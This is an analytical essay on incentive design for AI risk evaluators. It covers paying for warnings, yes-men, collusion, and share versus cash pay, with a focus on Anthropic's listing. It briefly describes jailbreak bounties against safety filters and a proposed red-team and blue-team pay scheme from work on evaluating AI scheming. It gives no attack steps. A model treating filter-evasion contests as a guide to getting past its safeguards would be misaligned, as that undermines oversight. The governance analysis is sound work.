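Paying for warnings makes it harder to reward effort. If the employer cancels a project, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. A careless engineer can report poor prospects, collect the payment and leave no evidence of carelessness. To keep engineers working hard, the employer has to raise the bonus for success to:

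*b = k/D*

Here *k* is the cost to the employee of working carefully. If the employer cancels every project with a chance of success below a cutoff *z*, *D* is how much careful work raises the average of the larger of *x* and *z*. A higher cutoff reduces *D* because careful work earns the employee nothing extra on projects that the employer cancels. The employer pays *z · b* for a warning that leads to cancellation.

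Suppose a safety filter earns its developer $1 million if it works and costs the developer $1 million if it fails. Careful work costs the engineer $20,000 worth of effort. If the engineer is careless, every value of *x* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Careful work makes high values more likely (the density is 2*x*) and raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds. The table shows amounts on top of the minimum salary.

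| Developer's policy | Bonus for success | Pay after cancellation | Average cost of bonuses | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | $120,000 | None | $80,000 | $253,000 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below one third | $162,000 | $54,000 | $110,000 | $285,000 |
| Cancel if it is below one half | $240,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 | $247,000 |

Launching loses the developer money on average whenever the chance of success is below one half, but the best policy in this example is to cancel only when the chance is below about one third. The developer therefore launches a filter with a 40% chance of success, despite an average loss of $200,000, to keep the engineer's incentive to do good work. Levitt and Snyder prove that, in their model, an employer that wants high effort should cancel some losing projects but never all of them.

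The developer also has to keep its promise not to cancel the others. Once the engineer has admitted that the chance is 40%, the developer would rather cancel. If the engineer expects this, the developer is back in the last row of the table, where it earns less than if it had never asked for warnings. The developer can avoid this by fixing the payments in advance and letting the engineer decide whether to cancel. Levitt and Snyder also suggest moving a team off site with its own budget, or giving a manager so many projects that they have no time to interfere in any of them.

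The advice to launch a product with a filter that will probably fail depends on the stakes being small compared with the cost of effort. If success earned $100 million and failure cost $100 million, cancelling when the chance of success is below one half, instead of below one third, would improve the project's average result by about $2.2 million and add only $60,000 to bonuses. The developer should then cancel almost every losing project and pay the engineer well for the warning. But no payment to the engineer would stop the developer from judging which projects are losing ones by its own losses alone, leaving out harm to other people.

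An employer pays nothing extra for warnings when it can act on them without affecting the project's outcome. For example, a company might license another firm's technology as a backup when its own project looks weak, but let the project run. Similarly, an AI developer could put a response team on standby for a launch. The launch still shows whether the engineer did good work, so the bonus for success can stay the same. But if the danger is severe, the developer needs to stop or change the release, which affects the outcome, so it has to pay extra for warnings again.

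Risk evaluators have less reason than engineers to hold back bad news because they usually test other people's work. Levitt and Snyder say that independent auditors are valuable because they have no part in the results they report. They add that an auditor who discovers a mistake in their own earlier audit has a reason to hide it. An evaluator who approved last year's model has the same reason to hide a weakness in this year's model if last year's model also had it.

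The employees in Levitt and Snyder's model care only about money and effort, so the model leaves out an engineer's shame at admitting failure in front of colleagues. It also assumes that if a project continues, everyone eventually learns how it turned out. But a weakness that could cause a catastrophe once in a thousand years may never produce an outcome that the employer can use to set pay.

### When the manager's opinion is the only check

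If no outcome will show whether an evaluator was right, a manager can judge the evaluator only against the manager's own opinion. Prendergast (1993) shows in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this gives workers a reason to report what their manager already believes.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know a number, such as the best setting for part of a design. A worker can estimate the number, and working harder makes the estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate. If no other evidence about the number will ever appear, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages work, because a more accurate estimate will usually be closer to the boss's.

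The trouble starts when the worker has some idea of what the boss thinks. In a simplified version, the report that earns the most is:

*report = (1 − q) · own estimate + q · expected opinion of the boss*

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the worker relies on what they have heard about the boss's opinion. Suppose an evaluator's tests put a model at 70 on a 100-point scale of danger, but the evaluator has heard that the head of research expects about 40. The evaluator reports 70 if *q* is 0, 55 if it is 0.5 and 40 if it is 1. If the company requires extra safeguards above 60, the model avoids them even when *q* is only 0.5. If *q* is 1, the head of research gets their own guess back and may take it as independent confirmation. The head of research cannot correct the report without knowing what the evaluator had heard.

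An employer can remove the incentive to conform by not tying pay to what staff report, but this also removes their incentive to investigate carefully. Prendergast finds that giving up incentive pay may still be better. He also finds that the desire to conform is likely to lead to more centralized decisions. At an AI developer, that would mean executives relying more on their own judgment and less on their evaluators'.

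Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that employers don't have to choose between effort and truthful reporting, because a better-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get a worker to do both. Whether an employer faces the conflict therefore depends on which contracts it can write. A company that bases bonuses on a manager's general year-end impression is probably closer to Prendergast's case. It could still reduce the problem cheaply by having evaluators record their estimates before executives give an opinion, which brings *q* close to 0.

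Promotions can have the same effect as bonuses. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little further information arrives. Both conditions are likely when an executive is already convinced that a model is safe and the danger is rare.

Career prospects can also push people to disagree too much. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu examine cases in which only the employee knows how accurate their information is. Such an employee may go against an instruction in order to appear capable. An ambitious evaluator might therefore raise a false alarm even if no bonus rewards it. A manager who tries to encourage honesty by promoting people who disagree strengthens the incentive to disagree for show.

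Prendergast's model also leaves out pride in accurate work and fear of blame. An evaluator who worries about an investigation after a disaster would want the original score of 70 on record. But fear of blame can also lead evaluators to warn too often, since someone who warns about everything can't be accused of missing a danger.

### When a colleague gains from silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, adds another person who would benefit if the evaluator kept quiet about bad news. In his model, a worker produces something, a supervisor gets information about the worker's performance, and an employer relies on the supervisor's report. At an AI developer, these three could be a product team, a risk evaluator and the executives.

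If the supervisor and the worker cannot make side deals, the employer can get honest reports simply by paying the supervisor a fixed salary, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. The employer can use those reports to set the worker's pay as if it had watched the work itself.

Reports can become less reliable when the person reporting can make a side deal with the person being reported on. In Tirole's example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The employer would like to pay the worker less for faulty pieces, so the worker gains if the engineer reports fewer of them, and can share that gain with the engineer. If the employer has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports are worthless and the employer would be better off not hiring one. If the employer later learns something about the true quality, it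 can tie the engineer's pay to that, so that lying costs the engineer more.

In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor has evidence that they can hide but not forge. The employer can get an honest report by paying the supervisor at least as much as the worker would pay for silence. Suppose a product manager will lose a $200,000 bonus if an evaluator's report delays a launch. The manager can't easily hand over cash, but can offer computing time, a recommendation for promotion or a place on an attractive project. If the evaluator values the best of these offers at $100,000, the reward for reporting has to be worth at least that much. In the earlier example, where the evaluator also loses $150,000 on shares and findings are confirmed half the time, the bonus needed for a confirmed finding rises from $300,000 to $500,000.

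Tirole expected most side payments to take forms other than money. His evidence that supervisors protect the people they watch comes partly from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers had great difficulty getting information about the shops from the foremen. These studies describe loyalty within a group, which could exist without an exchange of favors. A larger bonus might do little to change it.

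Long relationships make side deals easier to sustain, because each party can expect a favor in return later. Tirole uses this to explain why organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer could rotate evaluators between product teams, although they would then know each system less well.

In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) finds that in her model, the possibility of collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information, roughly evidence that others can check. A saved record of an AI model attacking a practice network is much harder evidence than a tester's feeling that the model's tone is wrong. A developer that automatically keeps all test records therefore leaves colleagues with less to bargain over.

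Automatic records do not help if the evaluator stops testing before finding anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A product manager might similarly persuade an evaluator that three days of tests are enough. In this model, the employer can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. AI developers may not be able to ignore them, because tests for a hidden skill can take weeks and find nothing.

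Tirole assumes that the employer wants to hear the truth. If the executives would rather not know about a danger, they have no reason to pay for a report about it. An evaluator who wants to warn someone outside the company then has to rely on whistleblower law.

### Giving opposed causes to different people

An employer can also assign one person to argue for a release and another to argue against it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain when this produces more information than asking one neutral person to investigate both sides. In their model, the employer cannot observe how hard people search for information, and pays them according to the final decision.

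Suppose a developer will release a model to a limited group of customers unless it learns more. Evidence of danger would lead to a delay, and evidence that the safeguards work well would lead to a full release. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the limited release goes ahead. Searching for either kind takes $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds half the time.

A single investigator who earns a bonus for changing the decision has no reason to do both searches and report everything. One search changes the decision half the time. Two fully reported searches also change it half the time, because the decision changes only when exactly one succeeds, so the extra $10,000 of effort doesn't raise the expected bonus. An investigator who finds both kinds of evidence would do better to hide one, since reporting both leaves the decision unchanged.

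The developer could instead pay one person $40,000 if the decision is to delay and another $40,000 if it is to release fully. When both search for evidence, each is paid a quarter of the time and earns $10,000 on average, which just covers the effort. Neither has a reason to hide evidence for their own side, so the executives hear about evidence for both.

This result is useful for AI developers because most of them already have product teams that benefit from a release. An evaluator whose job is to argue for delay gives executives someone who looks for the opposing evidence. But each advocate will hide evidence that helps the other side, so the arrangement works only if both have enough time and access to find it themselves. If a large product team faced two evaluators with a week for testing, executives would get one-sided evidence. An advocate for delay also has a reason to exaggerate,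 so executives need to be able to check the evidence.

When a company compares its experts with each other, differences in reputation can discourage honest reporting. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who care about their careers. Both can report honestly if they start with equal reputations, but if one has a better reputation, that expert may deliberately misreport to make the comparison less informative and keep the advantage. A developer that asks a famous researcher and a new evaluator for separate opinions may therefore learn less than it expects.

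Evaluators may also fail to report a danger because they have persuaded themselves that it isn't there. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) studies collective denial in organizations where people's feelings about the future affect how they interpret and remember bad news. A bonus for reporting has little effect on someone who believes there is nothing to report. A colleague assigned to look for danger may be harder to reassure, but one who owns the same shares and hopes for the same launch could come to share the belief.

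## Whether risk evaluators should be paid in shares

An evaluator who owns no shares loses nothing on the stock market by reporting a danger, so the developer needs no large bonus to offset the loss. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed for this reason that developers pay risk evaluators in cash. His argument has four steps:

1. Risk evaluators own shares in the developer they work for.
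2. Those shares would probably lose value if a warning led the developer to stop building or releasing models.
3. The prospect of losing money changes what evaluators find or what they say.
4. Cash pay would remove the conflict.

Scholl thought this failing was more basic than anything in the older debates about elaborate designs for safe AI, because a developer could fix it by changing a pay package.

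### What a warning costs its author

Safety staff seem to own shares. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness equity on top of salary, and Anthropic gives stock to staff across the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a grantmaking organization to help design the character of Anthropic's models. When Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, Carlsmith replied that it makes up a large part of total pay at AI companies. No developer has published how much equity its evaluators hold, and an evaluator's financial stake in a single model depends on the employer. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, also sells advertising and cloud computing, so one delayed model should affect its share price less than it would at a company that mainly sells AI models.

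Whether the shares would fall depends on the warning. Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week delay in November 2026, but a delay that short leaves the business intact. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if this fails. An evaluator who judged that work too dangerous to continue would threaten much of the company's value. Carlsmith expects equity holders to lose the most from a decision such as dropping out of the race. Evaluators paid in shares therefore have the strongest conflict of interest over the warnings that matter most to the public.

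### How a stake affects judgment

An evaluator paid in shares could keep quiet about a known danger to protect the shares' value. Psychologists have focused more on honest people who don't notice that their interests are biasing their judgment.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, gave participants the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors valued the company for their client, then gave a private estimate and earned money for coming close to the view of impartial experts. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reported that the private estimates of sellers' auditors averaged 30% higher than those of buyers' auditors.

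The gap remained even when accuracy paid better, which suggests that the auditors believed their own numbers and weren't merely telling their clients what they wanted to hear. Professionals showed bias too. In another study described in the 2002 article, 139 working auditors were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

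An older experiment suggests that much of the bias arises when people read the evidence already knowing which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Each participant predicted what a judge would award, with a small payment for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. When participants knew their side before reading the file, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted awards about $18,600 higher than those on the driver's side. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

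Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence. Evaluators who promise to sell their shares if they find something serious will already have interpreted the test results as shareholders, so avoiding this bias would require paying them in cash before testing begins.

These experiments used ambiguous material. An evaluator who watches a model break into a practice network has less to interpret than someone valuing a company. The bias should be larger where the evidence is unclear, as when Anthropic admitted that it had come to rely on subjective judgment to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds. The experiments also used small sums rather than company shares, so they cannot show how much a stake worth millions would distort an evaluator's findings.

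### Whether people notice their own bias

An Anthropic employee who owns shares disagreed with Scholl in the comments on Carlsmith's post. The employee said they had never noticed the shares affecting their arguments when they pushed internally for things that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

Research supports the reader's view. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed medical residents about gifts and visits from drug companies. Of those who answered, 61% said that such contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors. Some residents may have been right about themselves, but they cannot nearly all have been right about both themselves and their colleagues.

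The employee also pointed to their own behavior, which is harder to dismiss. They had found it easy to pledge half their equity to charity, and they put less work into reducing their taxes than someone driven by money would. They accepted that many things biased them, including their friends and their secure, high-status job, but thought the value of the shares contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the bias. That may be true of this employee, who did not claim it was true of everyone.

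To find out whether owning shares affects evaluators' judgment, a developer could give the same test records to evaluators with and without shares, ask each for a private estimate of the danger, and compare the two groups. This would be more reliable than employees' introspection. Assigning evaluators to cash or shares at random would be better still, because those who choose cash may already be more worried.

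Disclosing evaluators' shareholdings would cost less than paying them in cash, but it can make their advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers examine a jar of coins and advise people who could see it only from a distance on its value. Advisers who earned more when the other person guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. An executive who knows that an evaluator owns shares may also struggle to work out how far to correct the evaluator's report.

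### Staff who risked their shares

OpenAI once gave departing staff a much stronger reason to stay silent than the risk of lowering the share price. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. The evaluator in the earlier example, who stood to lose $150,000 by giving a warning, could lose the full $1.5 million by breaking such an agreement.

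Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. After the *Vox* report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have existed. Within days OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company. Anthropic also used secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith calls them bad but notes that Anthropic has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

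OpenAI's withdrawal removed a penalty that the company controlled. The ordinary conflict of interest remains, because former employees who still own shares can lose money if their public warnings damage the company.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, giving up equity that was due to vest two months later, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Nolan reported that on the day the company listed, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. He also held equity in OpenAI, but the ban would have hurt that company too, which weakens any suspicion that he was trying to profit from a rival's trouble.

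Coxon's resignation makes it hard to argue that he warned the public for money. But it is weak evidence of how unvested shares affect other employees, because someone who decides to wait two more months and say nothing doesn't make the news. Coxon also spoke out by leaving, and a developer can no longer use a former employee's judgment on its next model.

Other staff say they would give up their shares if safety required it. Carlsmith has said that he may give up his if his role or the wider situation changes, and the Anthropic employee had considered irrevocably committing all their equity to donations. These statements are probably sincere, but they describe a future decision in which the danger is plain. A real evaluator may face an unclear test result and a colleague with a harmless explanation for it. Carlsmith has at least prepared for that decision by trying to keep his finances comfortable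 enough that he could leave Anthropic or see its shares fall.

### What cash pay leaves in place

Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares removes only part of the financial pressure not to issue a warning, because they could still lose their jobs. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares each year. A warning would cut the value of one year's shares by $150,000. It would also raise the chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and dismissal would cost the evaluator a year's pay, which adds an expected loss of $100,000. Paying the whole $2 million in cash would remove the loss on shares, which is three fifths of the total. That fraction would be smaller if the developer were quicker to dismiss people who cause delays.

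Promotion works in the same way, and the evaluator's friends may all have shares. In the experiment with the fictional company, working for one side was enough to bias the auditors. An evaluator on a cash salary still works for the developer and spends time with the people who built the model, so they may be biased too.

Family ties can make the form of pay almost irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), Scholl asked whether he would try to convert equity into cash before working on AI policy. Karnofsky replied that selling his wife's shares would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company she helped to run. He added that the shares carried important voting rights. Few evaluators are in his position, but many have a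 partner, a housemate or close friends at the developer they evaluate.

Evaluators can also have a financial stake in the industry through other investments. Carlsmith already held shares in public companies whose value is tied to AI. Scholl thought people with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell those shares too, but considered them a smaller problem, since an employee has far more influence over the value of their own company than over that of any other.

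The case for cash still holds, because removing $150,000 of a $250,000 loss is worthwhile even if $100,000 remains. But Scholl's word "simply" is an overstatement, and a developer that switched to cash could not then describe its evaluators as independent.

### The case for keeping evaluators in shares

Some people who otherwise favor cash still see a use for shares, because a warning is more convincing when it costs its author money. An evaluator who can tell colleagues that they all stand to lose from a delay may persuade them more easily than one who loses nothing. Scholl answered that a developer should act on the evaluator's estimate of the risk, preferably under rules set in advance, and that its procedures are flawed if the decision depends on how much the evaluator stood to lose. The person who had raised the point agreed with this ideal but doubted that developers would meet it,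 and still concluded that evaluators should be paid in cash.

Evaluators paid in shares give more credible warnings, but they also miss more dangerous models. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. If paid in shares, they warn about five of the dangerous models and one safe one, so five of their six warnings are right. If paid in cash, they warn about nine of the dangerous models and nine safe ones, so only half their warnings are right. Executives therefore have good reason to put more trust in warnings from evaluators paid in shares, but those evaluators miss five dangerous models, while those paid in cash miss one. A second team can check a doubtful warning, but it has nothing to check when the evaluators gave none.

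When an evaluator who owns shares warns of a risk that could lower their value, people outside the company are less likely than colleagues to recognize the sacrifice. One reader of Carlsmith's post observed that many people dismiss warnings of human extinction as marketing, because they think a frightening product sounds powerful. Such people would be suspicious of an evaluator who owns shares, so an evaluator who expects to speak to the public is better off owning none.

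A more practical worry is that colleagues may trust evaluators less if they have their own pay scheme. Colleagues may start to see them as outsiders, or as a rival camp devoted to AI safety, and support them less when they stop a launch. But loyalty between evaluators and engineers, which helps engineers accept bad news, can also make evaluators slow to deliver it. A developer can keep the two groups close in other ways, such as seating them together, and most colleagues don't need to know how each person is paid.

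A large AI company could probably afford to replace its risk evaluators' shares with cash. One participant in the 2024 discussion estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 technical staff would cost about $600 million a year, and others replied that only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million per employee, replacing the equity of 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi.

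Evaluators might object to cash pay more than the finance department would. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that Anthropic bought back staff shares in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The company listed the following year at about $1.5 trillion. It issued new shares in between, so each share gained less than the 24-fold rise in valuation. Even so, an evaluator who had taken $1 million in cash in 2025 would have seen a colleague's $1 million in shares grow many times over. If a developer offers evaluators only the cash value of the shares on the day they are granted, ambitious people may prefer to build models instead.

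Carlsmith distinguishes Scholl's proposal, which would pay safety staff cash comparable to what others earn, from an informal expectation that they refuse equity and accept a large pay cut. He warns that the pay cut would make safety work less attractive to strong researchers who care about safety but also about money. He decided to accept equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate more, but also for security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. His reasons suggest that few staff are likely to refuse equity voluntarily.

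A developer would also have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator. Testers clearly do, but other staff also assess risk as part of their work. Protection engineers judge whether their own filters are good enough, researchers notice odd behavior while training a model, and people move between these jobs. One participant wanted no technical or policy staff to hold shares in the company's profits, so that more people could assess the evidence without a financial stake in it. Scholl's narrower version is easier to afford, but it requires a list of the people whose judgment informs release decisions, and a developer that cannot produce one has a problem regardless of how it pays them. Executives are the hardest case because they have the most influence and the largest holdings. Paying only the evaluators in cash would improve the evidence, but the executives receiving it would still have a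 greater conflict of interest than the evaluators had when they held shares.

### Shares that pay only if AI turns out well

The same participant suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely brought enormous benefits. Its holders would lose nothing by delaying a dangerous release, provided the delay did not reduce the chance of a good outcome.

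Windfall equity changes little if a catastrophe kills everyone, because ordinary shares would be worthless then too. It matters more when a developer would grow rich while the public bore the damage, because holders of windfall equity, unlike ordinary shareholders, would not gain from that outcome.

If the shares paid out only when the evaluator's own company built the beneficial AI, the evaluator would still want that company to build it first. If they paid out regardless of who built it, the evaluator would lose that reason to hurry, but also most of the reward for doing good work. For example, if the shares would pay $5 million and one careful evaluation raises the chance of a good outcome by a hundredth of a percentage point, that evaluation adds $500 to the evaluator's expected payout.

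Someone would also have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had turned out well, and there is no accepted way to measure that. Applicants who expect AI to go badly would put little value on the shares, so the scheme could discourage the most worried people from applying. The shares would work better as an addition to cash pay than as a replacement for it.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

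While Anthropic was private, an evaluator who wanted to remove the conflict of interest by selling all their shares often could not. In the 2025 buyback, staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million. Someone with $20 million in shares could therefore sell only a tenth of them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that buybacks and other arranged sales totaled billions of dollars before the listing.

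Staff will eventually be able to sell most of their shares on the public market, but lock-up rules delay this. They could sell 10% on the first day, and a further 35% is released after the 2026 annual results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists a still larger release after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that is earlier. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

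For an evaluator with 10,000 shares, a warning that cut the price by 10% from the first day's close of about $97 would cost about $97,000. If the evaluator sold 45% of the shares as soon as the rules allowed and the price had not changed, such a warning would still cost about $53,000. The founders, who have far more influence over releases, have to keep most of their exposure for longer.

After these early windows, most staff must sell through trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many employees. An evaluator who discovers a danger therefore cannot rush to sell shares before reporting it. The law also generally forbids setting up a plan while knowing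 important facts that are not public, and evaluators who test unreleased models often know such facts.

The plans give evaluators a new reason to delay reporting problems. Suppose an evaluator has arranged to sell 2,000 shares next Friday and finds a serious weakness this week. Reporting it before the sale could cost the evaluator $19,000. Waiting until the following Monday would avoid that loss, and the evaluator could easily justify the delay by repeating the test. A developer could prevent this by having its risk evaluators sell all their shares on a fixed schedule before they start work on a new model, much as outside auditors may not own shares in their clients.

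A listed developer can also pay evaluators in cash more easily, because it can raise money by selling new shares. But staff can now see the share price every minute, and it moves a lot. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. An evaluator who has just lost much of a fortune on paper may be more reluctant to risk the rest, or may start to treat the shares as a gamble and stop thinking about them. Nobody has yet published evidence on which reaction is more common.

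### Whether giving shares away removes the conflict

Many Anthropic employees have pledged part of their stock to charity, and the company matches these pledges. A colleague replying to Carlsmith's post said that relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, while later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares for these matches.

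A pledge reduces the employee's own loss when the share price falls, but the match increases the loss to the employee's chosen charities. The table shows the effect of a 10% fall on someone who starts with $1 million in shares and pledges the maximum.

| Employee | Personal loss | Loss to charities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Later employee, 1:1 match on a quarter | $75,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
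| Early employee, 3:1 match on half | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

An evaluator who cares as much about fighting malaria as about owning a second home has a larger stake in the share price after pledging shares to charity than before. The Anthropic employee who doubted Scholl accepted that pledged money is a source of bias, but argued that their own equity hardly added to it. Colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes, so this employee would want the company to succeed even without owning any shares. If so, paying such an evaluator in cash would not remove the conflict of interest either.

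Pledging shares to charity does not let employees part with them any sooner. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's staff had to wait for the company to open a donation round. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that it did so in November 2025, a year and a half late, and gave employees only a short time to decide.

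At Anthropic, thezvi notes, employees' special voting shares depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. An evaluator paid only in cash would have no stock to pledge, and so would get almost none of these votes unless the company changed the rule for evaluators.

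## Contracts that tie pay to safety results

A risk evaluator on a cash salary has no shares that could lose value, but also earns nothing extra for finding a danger. A developer that wants to reward careful work has to choose a result to pay for, such as confirmed flaws, years without an incident, accurate forecasts of risk, or test scores and completed procedures. In each case, staff may find ways to improve the measured result without making the system safer.

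### Pay for each confirmed flaw

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) suggests pay rules for a contest in which a red team attacks the protections around a model and a blue team builds and repairs them. A flaw can delay the launch, so a red team that wants a quick launch has a reason not to search too hard. Balesni and his co-authors would tie part of the red team's pay to the flaws it finds, with more pay for bigger flaws, and they add that its members might hold no stock options. The two suggestions work best together, because a tester without equity needs a much smaller bonus than the $300,000 in the earlier example.

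The reward for a severe flaw has to be much larger than the reward for a minor one to make testers look for severe flaws. Suppose a tester can either find a minor flaw every day, worth $1,000, or spend the day looking for a severe one with a 1% chance of success. The reward for the severe flaw must exceed $100,000 for that search to pay more on average. Even then, a tester who looks only for severe flaws has a 37% chance of finding none in 100 working days, so one who dislikes risk will still prefer the minor flaws.

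Testers can also raise the count without finding more flaws. One weakness in a filter may let through 20 differently worded requests, and a tester paid per finding would rather report 20 flaws than one. The developer can count findings with the same cause as one flaw, but engineers and testers may disagree about the cause, and both have money at stake.

Balesni and colleagues also suggest paying the blue team more if the red team gives up after fewer rounds of attack. This can give the two teams a reason to collude. Suppose a confirmed flaw earns the red team's tester $20,000 and costs the blue team's engineer $5,000. The two gain $15,000 between them if the engineer leaves a weakness in the filter and tells the tester where to look. If the flaw costs the engineer $40,000 instead, they are $20,000 better off between them if the tester keeps quiet about a real weakness. Only equal amounts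 remove both temptations, but then the developer can't set each bonus to suit the work.

They also suggest hiding the details of successful attacks from the blue team, so that it has to build protections that work against attacks it has never seen. They would give its members stock to align them with the organization's long-term interests. But stock also rewards an early launch, so an engineer who holds it has mixed motives. They call the design of these incentives an open problem and did not test any of them.

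Developers already pay outsiders bounties for finding flaws. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past Constitutional Classifiers, a new set of filters meant to block questions about chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filters on every question. Four winners shared $55,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, so the prizes came to about $15 an hour. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

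Bounty hunters usually own no shares in the developer and have no job there to lose, so a modest prize can be enough to get them to report what they find. But a prize that goes only to the first success gives nobody a reason to look for a second flaw. Outsiders also test protections that the developer considers ready for attack, not half-trained models whose abilities nobody has measured yet. An unclaimed $25,000 prize shows only that the people who tried for that amount did not succeed. A criminal who could make $1 million from the same flaw has reason to spend 40 times as much on finding it.

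### Pay that later incidents can cancel

The engineers who build protections, called the blue team, affect what happens long after launch. Balesni and colleagues suggest tying the team's pay to the number and severity of real incidents over a set number of years, so that its engineers prepare for attacks the red team never tried. A developer can defer a bonus and cancel it if an incident occurs, or pay the bonus at once and claw it back after an incident.

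Suppose careful work costs an engineer $100,000 in effort and cuts the yearly risk of an incident from 2% to 1%. The developer pays a bonus only after *T* years without an incident. Care raises the engineer's chance of getting it by:

*0.99^T − 0.98^T*

Over three years, a careful engineer has a 97.0% chance of keeping the bonus, and a careless one has a 94.1% chance. Because care raises the chance by only 2.9 percentage points, the bonus has to be about $3.4 million to make the effort worthwhile. A careless engineer would still collect $3.2 million on average. A clean three-year record is weak evidence of careful work, because it is only 3% more likely after careful work than after careless work.

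A longer wait makes the record more informative, but people prefer to be paid sooner. The last column of the table assumes that staff value money 10% less for each year they wait, while the developer does not mind waiting.

| Years of deferral | Effect of care on the chance of payment | Bonus needed if staff don't mind waiting | Developer's average cost if staff discount by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
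| 1 | 1.0 point | $10.0 million | $10.9 million |
| 3 | 2.9 points | $3.4 million | $4.4 million |
| 5 | 4.7 points | $2.1 million | $3.3 million |
| 10 | 8.7 points | $1.1 million | $2.7 million |
| 20 | 15.0 points | $0.7 million | $3.7 million |

In this example, a wait of about ten years costs the employer least. If staff discounted future pay by 20% a year, the cheapest wait would be about five years. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyzes this trade-off in general. In its model, the employer keeps waiting as long as the new information is worth more than the extra pay that impatient staff demand. If staff are impatient but don't mind risk, the best contract rewards only the best possible record and pays out on at most two dates.

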